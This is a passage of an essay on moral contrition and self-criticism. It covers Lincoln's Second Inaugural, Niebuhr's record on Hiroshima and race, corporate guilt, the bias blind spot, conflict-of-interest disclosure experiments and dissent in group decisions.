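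Lincoln gave his own explanation of the address in a letter of 15 March to Thurlow Weed, a New York newspaper publisher and fellow Republican. He thanked Weed for complimenting the address and said he expected it to wear well, though it was "not immediately popular". (Weed's letter of 4 March praises a different speech, Lincoln's reply to the committee that notified him of his re-election, so Lincoln was mistaken unless Weed praised the address elsewhere.) Lincoln wrote that people are not flattered by being shown that God's purpose has differed from theirs. He thought somebody needed to tell them anyway, and that he was the right person, because "whatever of humiliation there is in it, falls most directly on myself".

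This was shrewd, because Northerners could have dismissed the same message from a Confederate as malice and from an abolitionist as boasting. They could hardly say that Lincoln was exempting himself, since he had led the side he was judging. But a president who has just won an election and is about to win a war can bear more humiliation than most people.

Douglass went to the White House reception that evening, and two policemen at the door told him they had orders to admit no black people. He got a message to Lincoln, who had him brought in, greeted him as "my friend Douglass" and insisted on hearing his opinion of the speech. "Mr. Lincoln, that was a sacred effort," Douglass said. Douglass explains in the 1881 edition of the memoir that neither Lincoln nor anyone else had given such orders, and that the policemen were following an old custom, "the outgrowth of slavery".

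### What the Union gave up

One can tell contrition from fine words by asking who saw the flaw, whether the agent admitted its part in it, what the agent gave up, and who could check.

Niebuhr was impressed that Lincoln saw the flaw while still running the war, but the abolitionists had seen it long before. In an 1876 speech that Morel quotes, Douglass said that Lincoln had seemed "tardy, cold, dull, and indifferent" from the abolitionists' point of view, but "swift, zealous, radical, and determined" by the standard of what the country would accept. Douglass is as good an example as any of a critic who is not hostile, and Lincoln at least asked for his opinion.

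Lincoln's admission was plain but general. He did not mention the Northern merchants who traded in slave-grown cotton, or the Northern officials who sent runaways back. He also spoke only for himself, since a president can confess on a country's behalf without the country agreeing.

The Union kept fighting. On 3 February Lincoln had met Confederate envoys at Hampton Roads, Virginia, and refused them a cease-fire. He demanded that the Confederacy disband its armies and accept national authority everywhere, and the address did not soften those terms.

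Lincoln did give up the claim that God was simply on the Union's side. He had come close to making that claim in 1860, when he urged a New York audience to have faith that "right makes might". The Union was also giving up its toleration of slavery, which in 1861 he had promised to leave alone where it already existed. This was an enormous abatement, but contrition was not the only reason for it. In 1862 Lincoln had written that whatever he did about slavery, he did to save the Union, and he justified the Emancipation Proclamation partly as a military necessity. Most of the slaveholders who lost by emancipation were also on the Confederate side.

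Lincoln had the central idea of the address when he was losing the war, which weakens the objection that humility is easy for the winning side. In the late summer of 1862, with Confederate troops threatening Washington, he wrote in a private note that quite possibly "God's purpose is something different from the purpose of either party". He did not say so to the whole country until 1865. Niebuhr would not have minded the timing much, since he thought victors needed humility most. Still, the peace would have been the real test of Lincoln's charity, and an assassin killed him six weeks after the speech.

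Niebuhr applied the model to the Cold War. He thought it ruled out pretending that communism was just a more egalitarian kind of democracy and that discussion might therefore settle the quarrel. It also ruled out endlessly contrasting freedom with tyranny, because this taught Americans nothing about the corruptions of freedom on their own side or why communism attracted people in poor countries. He admitted that the United States and the Soviet Union did not read the same Bible. This matters less than it may seem to, because Lincoln could judge his own side by any standard that side accepted. A shared Bible did make it easier for him to include the enemy in what he said.

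Erwin is less impressed, finding that Niebuhr relied almost exclusively on the one speech and took little interest in Lincoln's life until the 1960s, so that his Lincoln reflected his own opinions. Niebuhr used Lincoln to rebuke the Swiss theologian Karl Barth for calling on the West to fight the Nazis, and again for keeping quiet when Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian revolt of 1956. "Almost a perfect model" also describes the speech better than the presidency, since Lincoln repeatedly suspended habeas corpus, the right of prisoners to have a court review their detention. Marty calls this one of the dark marks on Lincoln's record, and Niebuhr left it out of the 1952 book.

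Congress and the voters could check whether the Union treated the South without malice. The freed people knew best whether the peace was also just, but hardly any of them could vote in March 1865.

### Whether shared guilt blurs the wrong

An enslaved woman in Georgia also lived in "the South" and suffered from the war. It is hard to see what share of the guilt could be hers, or why she of all people should "judge not". If the whole nation is guilty, her owner is only one sinner among millions.

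American Heritage's *Malice Toward None* stresses that Lincoln clearly identified slavery as the reason for the war. He also held both North and South guilty of slavery, but did not blame both for starting the war. The address mentions slaves only as people whom others have robbed and whipped, so the "us" who should not judge are, in effect, white Americans.

Admitting a small share of guilt does not make anyone else's share smaller. Suppose two brothers have lived for years off the work of a man they never paid. One beat him, and the other only sold the goods he made. If the second brother admits that he profited, the first is no less guilty of the beatings.

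But the brothers may then make up with each other and forget the workman. They can forgive each other for their quarrel, but not for what they did to the workman. Lincoln's address has this weakness. He imagines the wealth from slavery being "sunk" in the war rather than paid to the people who earned it. In the last sentence he asks the nation to care for the soldier, his widow and his orphan. This includes black soldiers and their families, but he does not otherwise mention the four million people coming out of slavery.

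The reconciliation that followed the Civil War harmed black Americans. On inauguration day Douglass caught the new vice-president, Andrew Johnson, looking at him with contempt, and told his companion that Johnson was "no friend of our race". Johnson became president six weeks later. By 1878, when Douglass spoke in New York on Decoration Day, the holiday for the Union dead, armed white Southerners had driven black voters from the polls. Well-meaning Northerners were proposing to lay flowers on both Union and Confederate graves. In 1888, after visiting South Carolina and Georgia, Douglass gave the speech known as *I Denounce the So-Called Emancipation as a Stupendous Fraud*.

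Morel replies that malice, not charity, wrecked the attempt to rebuild the South. On his reading, Lincoln thought charity would be possible only if both sides accepted the war as a just punishment for slavery, and most white Southerners never did. Morel cites the historian Eugene Genovese, who found that Southern preachers saw defeat as God's punishment for misusing slavery. This let them confess while keeping the pretension that slavery itself was good.

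Morel is right about who committed the violence. But Northerners who were tired of the subject let it happen, and they could quote Lincoln's last sentence as they did. The address gives no guidance on what charity requires when the other side has not repented.

In an 1878 speech, printed as *Frederick Douglass on Remembering the Civil War, 1877*, Douglass said that he felt no malice toward the former slaveholders, some of whom had been "the slaves of the slave system", and he quoted Lincoln's call for charity with approval. But he would not let anyone use it to make the two causes equal: "There was a right side and a wrong side in the late war." To the slogan "Let us have peace" he added that the country must have "liberty, law, and justice first". On this view, Northerners who admitted their own part in slavery had good reason not to take revenge on the South, but their admission gave them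 no right to give up the freed people's votes and safety.

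## Niebuhr's own record on the atomic bomb and race

Niebuhr expected Christians to do roughly what he thought Lincoln had done. In a 1942 article that Erwin considers the best statement of his outlook, he asked them to be "in the battle and above it", fighting for a just cause while they "contritely acknowledge the sins of our own nations". He had two good chances to practise this himself, one just after his country used the atomic bomb against an enemy and the other while white Americans, the group he belonged to, were still oppressing their fellow citizens because of race.

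### Penitence for Hiroshima

American aircraft destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and much of Nagasaki three days later. American Heritage quotes President Truman calling the bomb the "most powerful weapon in the arsenal of righteousness". A group of clergymen, including the pacifist A. J. Muste, sent Truman a protest. Time reported that Bishop Oxnam and John Foster Dulles, a future secretary of state, also protested, but praised America's "capacity for self-restraint" after Japan surrendered.

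Niebuhr was less sure of himself. In 1943 he wrote that bombing revealed "the whole moral ambiguity of warfare", but also that a country could not renounce it without surrendering to an enemy who kept doing it. Van Dyke, in *‘Serenity’ in an Uncertain Age*, finds that Niebuhr cautiously supported the bombing of Hiroshima as the culmination of a strategy of total war that the United States had already adopted. But Niebuhr also agreed with critics that Americans had "reached the level of Nazi morality" in excusing the bomb because it shortened the war. That was the usual justification, so it is unclear how far he still supported the bombing.

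In his September 1945 article *Our Relations to Japan* (reprinted in 2020), Niebuhr argued that the demand for unconditional surrender had made little sense for Japan, where he thought the imperial house and some cautious industrialists could lead a move for peace. He wrote that "our racial pride contributed to the tension which finally resulted in war". He also warned that a nation may grow proud of having carried out God's judgment on others and then fall under the same judgment, which is close to Lincoln's argument. But most of his scorn was for other people, chiefly liberal journalists who wanted the emperor removed.

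Niebuhr was also one of the theologians behind *Atomic Warfare and the Christian Faith* (1946), a report to the Federal Council of Churches, an alliance of American Protestant denominations. They called the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki "morally indefensible", as quoted in *American Heritage*, confessed that Americans had "sinned grievously", and suggested relief work for the two cities as a token of guilt.

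Some Christians thought it wrong to express guilt toward a defeated enemy. In an *Editorial Note* for his magazine Christianity and Crisis, Niebuhr (1946) replied that many Christians had once thought their country too sinful to defend justice, and that many now thought it had proved its righteousness by doing so. He considered both groups wrong, writing that Americans had to defend justice "even though we were not righteous enough to do it".

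This contrition was real but limited. Niebuhr agreed with outsiders who had identified the wrong first, including pacifists he had attacked for years. He rejected the idea that victory had shown Americans to be righteous, and he backed a gesture that would require some sacrifice from them. But in the note he describes the wrong as the irresponsible use of the bomb "without warning", which leaves open whether a warning would have made it acceptable. Van Dyke says that the theologians also condemned the terror bombing of German and Japanese cities, which Niebuhr had treated as unavoidable in 1943. He could hold both views if he thought the bombing was both evil and necessary, but it would then be tragic in his own sense, and the people who ordered it would have no hidden flaw to discover.

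James B. Conant comes close to fitting that description. A chemist and the president of Harvard, he had helped direct the bomb project. His biographer Jennet Conant, in *From Triumph to Terror*, writes that he did not doubt the "correctness of the action taken", though he expected the public to recoil once it had forgotten the toll each extra day of war would have taken. In 1943 he had warned that a free country might need to let the end justify the means in wartime, but that this habit could destroy its liberty if people kept it afterwards. This reasoning shows that he knew he was accepting an evil.

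The defence works less well for Nagasaki. According to Jennet Conant, nobody met in the 75 hours after Hiroshima to consider whether to bomb a second city. The bomber command followed its original instructions to drop further bombs as they became available. If nobody made a fresh decision about Nagasaki, bombing it was not a tragic choice, and Niebuhr's word "irresponsible" seems fair.

Conant also worried that public doubts would spread. According to the Association for Asian Studies' *Historical Inquiry and the Public Memory*, he prodded Henry Stimson, the wartime secretary of war, into answering the doubters in 1947. Stimson wrote that the only alternative to the bomb had been an invasion with as many as half a million American casualties, a figure that was vastly inflated, according to the article. This looks like a mild case of hardening, because Stimson answered a moral question by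 exaggerating the case for what he had done.

### What James Cone found missing

Niebuhr put the crucifixion at the centre of his theology, but he said and did very little about lynching. James Cone, a black theologian who began teaching at Niebuhr's old seminary in 1969, asked how he could fail to see the cross in the lynching tree. In *The Cross and the Lynching Tree* (2011), Cone estimates that white Americans lynched nearly five thousand black men and women between 1880 and 1940.

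Niebuhr could have drawn the comparison between lynching and the crucifixion from the black poet Countee Cullen, who had written of a lynched man as the "victim of a newer Calvary". Niebuhr taught Cullen's work in a course on ethics and modern literature, and one of his students was the German theologian Dietrich Bonhoeffer. In one year in New York, Bonhoeffer read about lynching, taught Sunday school in Harlem and wrote about the "black Christ". Cone finds that Niebuhr cited no black intellectuals in his writings, though he taught near Harlem for more than thirty years.

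Niebuhr called racial hatred "the most vicious of all human vices", and in 1932 he wrote that white Americans would not give black people equal rights unless forced to. By the 1950s he was recommending patience. He welcomed the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against segregated schools, but also its later phrase "with all deliberate speed", because it gave the white South time to adjust. He even said that "separate but equal", the doctrine the Court had used to uphold segregation in 1896, "was a very good doctrine for its day". For advice on the South he relied on white moderates such as the novelist William Faulkner.

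Martin Luther King asked Niebuhr to sign a petition urging President Eisenhower to protect black children entering white schools. He declined. Niebuhr told his friend Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice, that such pressure would do more harm than good, and he thought white ministers from the South would be more effective.

That may have been an honest forecast. But Niebuhr had taught that people's errors tend to favour their own side, so as a white man who concluded that black people should wait, he had a particular reason to distrust his conclusion. King's answer to Faulkner also applies to Niebuhr: it is hardly moral "to encourage others patiently to accept injustice which he himself does not endure".

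The most damaging episode concerns the 1952 book. Schlesinger, a friend and admirer of Niebuhr, read the manuscript and used Niebuhr's own vocabulary to tell him that one irony perhaps deserved a mention: the relationship between "our democratic and equalitarian pretensions and our treatment of the Negro". Cone reports that Niebuhr left it out.

### What Niebuhr did about race

Much of the evidence in Niebuhr's favour comes from Cone too. As a pastor in Detroit in the 1920s, when the Ku Klux Klan nearly won the mayor's office, Niebuhr led the mayor's interracial committee. He took the work seriously, and wrote that thousands of people in the city were "really living in torment". But the committee's report did not cover what churches could do about segregation, and there is no sign that he tried to integrate his own church.

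After Niebuhr left for New York, two black people tried to join his old congregation, Bethel, and many members objected. The new pastor, Adelbert Helm, took the applicants' side and lost his job. Niebuhr had apparently criticised Helm's "unpedagogical methods". He wrote to the church council that barring people because of their race was completely disloyal to the gospel, and that no congregation was ready to be fully interracial. Cone thinks the letter shows Niebuhr blaming himself along with Bethel, but even if he felt guilty, he did not help Helm.

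His work in Mississippi is a better defence. In the 1930s he was president of the board of the Delta Cooperative Farm, where poor white and black farmers worked together to escape tenancy. He assured local white ministers that the farm would not unnecessarily challenge Southern prejudices, since he thought economic cooperation was worth having "even if scruples must be sacrificed to prejudices". On the train out of Mississippi he read about the public hanging of two black boys, aged sixteen and eighteen. Cone calls this a lynching, though it may have been an official execution, and asks how anyone could read about it and still think that economic justice could be pursued without challenging white supremacy. The question is a good one, but the compromise may have allowed the farm to exist, and it gave black farmers something they could use, whereas his refusal to sign King's petition did nothing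 for the children.

On 15 September 1963 Klansmen bombed a black church in Birmingham, Alabama, and killed four girls. A week later, as Guernica recounts, Niebuhr discussed the bombing on NBC with the black novelist James Baldwin. Niebuhr agreed that the white church had failed, and he called King "one of the great Americans of our day". He also seemed to approve of the two envoys President Kennedy had sent to Birmingham, a former football coach and a former secretary of the army, but Baldwin said, "It's an insult."

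When Niebuhr tried to turn the conversation toward class, Baldwin replied that he cared about Senators Eastland and Goldwater's power to keep him out of a home or a job, not whether they liked him. Niebuhr had been writing about power in this way for thirty years, but Cone thinks he missed much of what Baldwin was saying. Cone also criticizes Niebuhr for staying calm, a weaker charge because people show anger differently and a calm man can be very useful. But Niebuhr had done little about race since the Delta farm.

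### What he took back

Niebuhr could change his mind, sometimes in public. He supported American entry into the First World War. Open Letters Monthly's *The Schizophrenic Prophet* quotes his diary from the time, in which he says that watching soldiers practise with bayonets made him feel "a brazen hypocrite". He could not bring himself to join the pacifists, partly because he was of German descent and wanted to seem loyal, and he admitted that this "may be cowardly". He published parts of the diary in 1929, including some that did him no credit. The peace settlement disillusioned him and he became a pacifist, but Japan's conquest of Manchuria and the rise of Hitler led him to abandon pacifism.

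In these cases he saw from events that he was mistaken, and he gave up a position he had defended for years. He changed more slowly on race. The riots in American cities in the 1960s surprised him, and he admitted that he had failed to see how little the Civil Rights Act of 1964 had done for unemployed black people in the North. "I, for one, was slow to gauge its import," he wrote of the despair there, and he wondered "how we slept that long". After the 1967 riots and a national commission's report on them, he wrote that black Americans' dream of justice had become a "Nightmare". Malcolm X, who used to preach a few blocks from Niebuhr's seminary, had chosen the same word in 1963.

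When Cone published *Black Theology and Black Power* in 1969, the seminary's president, John Bennett, sent Niebuhr a copy and warned that he would find it hard to take. Niebuhr replied that he was less critical than Bennett expected. He thought Cone's anger was understandable, complained that the book ignored successes such as Thurgood Marshall's seat on the Supreme Court, and predicted that Cone would be "an excellent man on your faculty".

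These admissions are honest, and few famous men of his age made any. But Niebuhr had retired in 1960, so he had little to lose by making them. He stopped believing that the civil rights laws had dealt with the problem. Cone does not record Niebuhr expressing regret over King's petition or withdrawing his advice to be patient.

### Whether the theory survives its author

In The Christian Century's *Reading The Irony of American History 70 years later* (2022), the philosopher James K. A. Smith is appalled that Niebuhr could write in 1952 of "the justice which we have established in our society", when Southern states still segregated black people by law. He blames Niebuhr's use of "we", which presents some Americans' experience as everyone's. Feminist critics made a similar complaint about Niebuhr's account of sin. Smith nevertheless concludes that the book "almost performs the point it argues",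 because Niebuhr had just the kind of unconscious weakness that it describes.

By Niebuhr's definition, though, this is ironic only if one of his strengths helped cause the failure. Cone makes that connection when he says Niebuhr's realism made him conservative as well as radical. Niebuhr saw more clearly than most liberals how stubbornly white people would defend their position. He treated this stubbornness as a reason to force them in 1932, but as a reason not to push them too hard in the 1950s.

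Niebuhr's record on race fits his theory of irony but doesn't test it, because his admirers would also have credited the theory if he had written superbly about race. His claims are better judged separately. His record supports his claim that participants seldom see the irony of their own situation. It counts against the hope that humility, or at least a thorough understanding of it, will protect anyone, since he had thought hard about the pretensions of powerful groups and still missed one of his own group's.

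Niebuhr's record also counts against the claim that awareness leads either to contrition or to hardening. He knew about the omission after Schlesinger's note, but he neither repented of it nor defended it heatedly, and he published the book without the passage. Smith warns against sneering at Niebuhr with seventy years' hindsight. That is sensible advice in general, but Schlesinger pointed out the omission before the book was published.

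Niebuhr's relations with Jews support the claim that participants need outside observers. He began talking with Jews in Detroit, continued for the rest of his life, and eventually urged Christians to stop trying to convert them, a major concession for a Protestant theologian. Cone finds no comparable friendships between Niebuhr and black religious leaders or scholars. This contrast is what one would expect if conversation changed Niebuhr, but it can't prove that it did, since he may have sought out Jews because he already sympathised with them.

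Yet Niebuhr did have observers on race. Schlesinger told him what was missing from his book, King told him what he could do, and Helm showed him what he might lose by doing it, but he listened to other people instead. His requirement that a critic not be hostile may have made this easier, because people who have suffered a wrong are often bitter about it, and a comfortable listener can mistake bitterness for hostility. Niebuhr had come close to noticing this in Detroit, where he heard the lawyer Clarence Darrow attack the injustices of modern industry and thought that Darrow's bitterness had spoiled some of the effect. He then reconsidered, and wrote that it must be difficult to avoid bitterness "when you have eyes to see".

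Niebuhr's colleague Bennett did better on race, with Cone as a critic he could not avoid. Bennett's 1935 book *Social Salvation* did not mention racial injustice. After Cone joined the faculty, the two men talked about the omission, and in 1975 Bennett published a book that dealt with race.

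## Whether organisations can criticise themselves

Bennett could hardly avoid Cone, who taught at the seminary where Bennett was president. Most powerful people can avoid their critics, and a powerful country can do so even more easily. In chapter 7 of the 1952 book, Niebuhr asks what might discipline a country as strong as the United States. Much of his answer applies to any organisation that is used to getting its way.

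### Three disciplines of power

He takes three methods from democracies: distributing power, reviewing its use from outside and restraining it from within. Suppose a ferry company has carried passengers safely for thirty years and now believes it understands the sea better than weather forecasters do. A rival could break its monopoly, an inspector could review its decisions to sail, or its own captains could stay in port because they remember that they have sometimes been lucky.

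Niebuhr set aside the first method for relations between nations because it would be generations before any world government had the authority to try it. He expected American dominance to end only when new powers or alliances arose, but he did not think it was entirely bad. Dominant city-states had brought order to early Egypt and Mesopotamia, and he thought American power might do something similar for the non-communist world.

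He had more hope for review at the United Nations, though he expected it to do little to reconcile the communist countries with the rest. He reasoned that no nation can fully understand another's history and circumstances, so each has only "fragmentary wisdom". This becomes what he calls "bogus omniscience" when weak countries dare not challenge a strong one's opinion. He therefore hoped that Europe would unite enough to speak with one voice, and that Asian countries would gain enough of a voice to correct the bias of Western ones.

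Review depends partly on the distribution of power, because nobody has to listen to critics who have no power of their own. Delegates at the United Nations can embarrass a great power but can seldom make it change, so Niebuhr is too optimistic when he writes as if scrutiny there simply corrected the errors that come from pride.

The European statesman who worried about American idealism was grateful to the United States for saving Europe from communism, but feared that Europeans might end up in an American colony. His phrase for the danger, "too idealistic to correct yourself", describes an inner check that stops the other checks from working. If the ferry company's managers sincerely believe that they put safety first, for example, they may see the inspector as a nuisance. Niebuhr concluded that a sense of justice, which is what people usually mean by an inner check, may matter less than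 humility about how poorly nations understand the claims of others.

### Whether a group can be contrite

A country or a company may not be capable of humility or contrition. A ferry company can stop sailing in storms, but to be contrite it would also have to recognise its own part in a wrong. It has no mind apart from the minds of its staff, so perhaps only they can recognise anything.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups have judgments of their own. Part of their argument concerns voting. Suppose passengers on a ferry are hurt in a storm, and the ferry company's three directors meet to decide whether the company was to blame. They agree that it was to blame if and only if the storm was foreseeable and the ferry could have stayed in port.

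| | Was the storm foreseeable? | Could the ferry have stayed in port? | Was the company to blame? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but the majority opinions contradict one another. If the board votes on the two reasons for blame and accepts what follows from them, the company will blame itself although two of its three directors disagree. If the board votes only on whether the company is to blame, the company will deny blame although a majority accepts each reason. So counting the directors' opinions isn't enough to work out what the company thinks, and a group that wants to be consistent has to reason as a group.

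The example also shows that even if every director is honest and clear-headed, a board can fail to see a company's fault just by voting on the wrong question.

In *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, Björnsson and Hess (2017) argue that a company can also have something equivalent to guilt. They imagine Acme, a chemicals manufacturer whose goals include making a profit and protecting the environment. Acme's staff may not share these goals, but they act on them at work, and Acme revises its plans when circumstances change. Björnsson and Hess think such commitments play the same role as a person's beliefs and desires.

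On Björnsson and Hess's account, a person who feels guilty believes that she is to blame for something bad and keeps her attention on it. She feels sad about it, and perhaps angry with herself. She is disposed to admit blame, to put up with treatment that would otherwise be disrespectful, to compensate her victims and to change her ways. She does at least some of this directly because she did wrong, and not only to make other people less angry. Björnsson and Hess argue that actual companies can have structures that perform all the functions of guilt that matter for moral responsibility. For example, the ferry company might have a rule that the board hears about every injury before it hears about ticket sales, which would keep the directors' attention on the injuries much as guilt would.

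They leave out what guilt feels like because they do not see what the feeling adds once something else serves the same function. They admit that some readers will find the conclusion absurd and blame the method that led to it.

Amy Sepinwall, who teaches business ethics at the Wharton School, thinks the feeling is essential. In *The Unemotional Corporation* (2014), she points out that a corporation cannot appreciate what it is like to be the victim of a wrong. In a later chapter, she grants that a corporation may be a moral agent, but argues that only a being with emotions can experience guilt and that only a being capable of guilt is a proper target of blame. According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Amy Sepinwall on Blame Emotion and the Corporation*, she denies that her argument is a "blank check for corporate wrongdoing".

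LeBar (2019) insists that Björnsson and Hess have to find the relevant capacities in the collective itself, not just in its members. This is fair, because if the ferry company's directors feel guilty about the injured passengers, that guilt is their own and the company won't retain it after they leave.

Niebuhr's argument does not depend on the hard question of whether companies deserve blame. Either way, a company can record a judgment that it did wrong and stop doing what led to the wrong. Sepinwall's objection does point to a practical weakness, though. People who feel guilty have a reason to change even if nobody catches them, because guilt hurts. A company has to rely on the guilt of its staff, or on rules and records as a substitute, but staff can leave and a new manager can abolish the rules.

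### A test by conduct

An outsider can judge whether a company is contrite only by what it says and does. Björnsson and Hess's list still gives a fairly demanding test if the feelings are left out. The company has to say what it did wrong, including what it wrongly believed about itself. "We thought our record made us better judges of the weather than the forecasters" might be enough, but "we regret that passengers were hurt" would not. The company also has to compensate the passengers, accept treatment it would otherwise resent, such as an inspector on the bridge, and stop sailing against the forecast.

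The hardest requirement is that a company should criticise itself at least partly for its own sake. A purely calculating company might apologise, pay and reform only to avoid lawsuits, a possibility that Björnsson and Hess take seriously and allude to in their title. One solution is to define sincerity by its effects. *Corporate Sincerity* proposes that a company is sincere when the values it expresses guide what it says and does. If so, the best evidence comes from decisions that bring no credit. For example, an outsider could check whether a ferry company cancels a half-empty sailing in bad weather two years after an accident, when the journalists have gone and there is a new chief executive.

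No test of this kind can expose a company that behaves well only because it expects every lapse to come out. Such a company will still keep its ferries in port when it should, so passengers may not care about its motives. They should start to care if the inspectors lose their funding, because the company may then expect to get away with lapses.

### Learning about a bias

Whether a company passes the test depends on the people who run it, and psychologists have studied how people respond when they learn about a flaw in their own judgment. In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Pronin, Lin and Ross first asked 24 Stanford students how prone they and the average American were to eight common biases, such as taking credit for success and blaming failure on circumstances. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students gave themselves an average of 5.31 and the average American 6.75. Students in another class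 also rated themselves less biased than their classmates, giving themselves an average of 5.05 and their classmates 5.85.

The next study comes closest to Niebuhr's claim. The researchers asked 91 students to compare themselves with other Stanford students on six traits, including dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average overall. The students then read that 70 to 80 per cent of people overrate themselves in this way, and the researchers asked them how they would score on an accurate and objective measure. Only 19 of the 79 said they would score lower than they had rated themselves. Most of the others stood by their ratings, and 13 per cent of the 79 said they had been too modest.

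Some of those who stood firm were presumably right, since some people are more dependable than average. But if about half of the students were better than average, at least 33 of the 79 had overrated themselves. The study cannot show which ones, so a student who reads that most people are biased can always suppose that she is an exception.

The result has held up well. Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021), in *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, repeated the study with 43 students in Hong Kong and 621 American adults. Only 21 per cent of the students and 18 per cent of the Americans admitted any bias. These figures are not quite comparable with the original 24 per cent, because they include people who had not rated themselves above average.

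The students learned about a flaw that most people have, but most of them never accepted that they had it too. In Niebuhr's terms, they had not yet become aware of their own part in anything, so the study does not show that awareness fails to produce abatement. It does count against the hope that telling people about a bias will make them aware of it in themselves. Managers sent on a course about overconfidence may become good at noticing it in their company's rivals but not in themselves.

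They might also notice it in each other, which would be more useful. In their last study, Pronin and colleagues gave pairs of students a bogus test of social intelligence, then told one student in each pair that he had done well and the other that he had done badly. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the student told he had done well rated the test more highly. The researchers asked these students whether their scores had influenced their opinions, and they saw more influence on their partner (4.30 on a 7-point scale) than on themselves (3.57).

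The students more readily admitted faults with consequences they could not miss. They did not claim to procrastinate less than their classmates, or to predict better when they would finish a piece of work. Chandrashekar and colleagues, with much larger samples, found that people do see themselves as less prone to these faults than others, but the difference is smaller than it is for biases. So the ferry company may learn more by recording each time it sailed against the forecast and what happened next than by asking its captains whether they are overconfident.

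### Disclosing a conflict of interest

People often admit a possible bias because a rule requires it, as when a doctor tells patients that a drug company pays her. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that such admissions can make advice worse. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, gives the details. In the experiment, 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University played a game. Some of them, the estimators, saw six jars of coins for about ten seconds each, from three feet away, and guessed the value of each jar. Others, the advisers, examined the jars closely and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read.

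The experimenters always paid estimators for accurately guessing how much money was in the jars, which held $18.16 on average. They paid some advisers for the estimator's accuracy too, but paid others more if the estimator guessed too high. In some of the games with this conflict of interest, they disclosed it to the estimator in bold type under the advice.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, no note | Adviser paid for high guesses, with note |
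|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Advice minus the adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

The note more than doubled the amount by which advisers exaggerated. Estimators who saw it trusted the advice less, but not nearly enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Their errors grew and they seem to have earned less, although the fall in earnings narrowly missed statistical significance.

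Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect the estimator to discount what they say, or they may feel morally licensed to mislead someone who has been warned. The evidence for moral licensing is mixed. According to Deck and Tracy (2020), in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, the original team later found that advisers considered biased advice less wrong when there was disclosure. But Ismayilov and Potters (2013), in *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*, found no effect of disclosure on advisers' moral attitudes or on how often they deceived people.

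When Sah (2019) repeated the main experiment from the team's follow-up paper, advisers again exaggerated, giving more biased advice after disclosure. The harm to the people they advised is less certain. The record for *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* in FORRT's replication database quotes Sah as finding "little or no support" for effects on them.

Deck and Tracy tested whether advisers would behave better if they had a reputation to lose. Their 72 subjects played many rounds, and the people receiving advice rated their advisers with stars and used the ratings to choose whom to consult. Advisers earned 75 cents for each person who chose them, plus 50 cents if that person picked a particular jar. There was little sign of bias until Deck and Tracy added disclosure.

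Other researchers have found that disclosure helps, for example when the people receiving advice can punish bad advisers. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to detect. The advisers often knew the range in which the true value lay, so anyone who went outside it was plainly lying. A doctor who prescribes the sponsor's drug can nearly always believe, or at least say, that it was best for the patient. Cain is defending Cain's own work, which is a reason for some caution. But the two researchers who tested punishment concede that bad advisers often escape it outside the laboratory because nobody can tell bias from bad luck.

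The results suggest that an admission can take the place of abatement. If the ferry company prints a warning about rough crossings on its tickets, its managers may feel freer to sail in bad weather, and may sincerely regard the warning as a sign of their care. The experiment does not show that awareness makes people worse, because all the advisers with a conflict of interest knew how they earned their money, with or without the note. The note changed only what the estimators knew. The advisers also did not choose to admit anything, since the experimenters printed the note.

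### Assigned critics and sincere ones

An organisation without critics can appoint one. The Catholic Church once had an official, known as the devil's advocate, who argued against candidates for sainthood. Many companies now ask somebody to play this role in meetings. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, has tested whether it works.

*How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) contains her account of the first study. Each participant considered a compensation claim, believing they were in a group of four, and learned that two of the others agreed with them that the sum should be low. In some groups the fourth member also agreed. In others, the fourth member argued for a high sum, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The researchers had written all the messages in advance, so the sincere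 dissenter and the devil's advocate used identical arguments. When participants then listed their thoughts about the case, those who had faced a devil's advocate tended to think of further reasons for the view they already held.

The first result might only have reflected participants' uncertainty about what the devil's advocate really believed, so Nemeth and colleagues ran a second study, published in 2001, with three versions of the role. In one, participants knew that the devil's advocate privately agreed with the arguments he made. In another, they knew that he disagreed, and in the third they did not know his view. This time the researchers counted and graded the solutions that participants proposed. The sincere dissenter did better than all three versions of the devil's advocate. Varol (2018) summarises the research as showing that dissent improves the number and quality of solutions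 only when it is genuine.

A devil's advocate who was known to believe his own arguments still had less effect than a sincere dissenter. Nemeth argues in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that this is because people cannot really argue with someone who is pretending. A sincere dissenter might be persuaded or might refuse to give way, so the others have to think about why an intelligent person would disagree with them. She adds that a dissenter can make them do this even when he is wrong. Niebuhr similarly thought a nation should examine false accusations for what they reveal about its own conduct.

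These studies measured what people thought and proposed, and the participants had no pretensions at stake. A board deciding whether it injured its passengers might resist a sincere critic more than students resist a stranger's opinion about somebody else's compensation. Still, the results imply that hearing the case against oneself is not enough to produce awareness, let alone abatement. People also have to take the case seriously, and they may become more confident after hearing it from someone who argues it only because it is their job. The ferry company would do better to find the captain who already thinks its sailings are reckless and make sure he can say so without being fired.

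### Court fools and organisational ones

The fool kept at many royal courts was also a kind of official critic. Custom let him say things in jest that would have got a minister dismissed. In Shakespeare's *King Lear*, the fool is one of the few people who tell the king that he was stupid to give away his kingdom. Lear has just banished an honest nobleman for saying much the same thing seriously.

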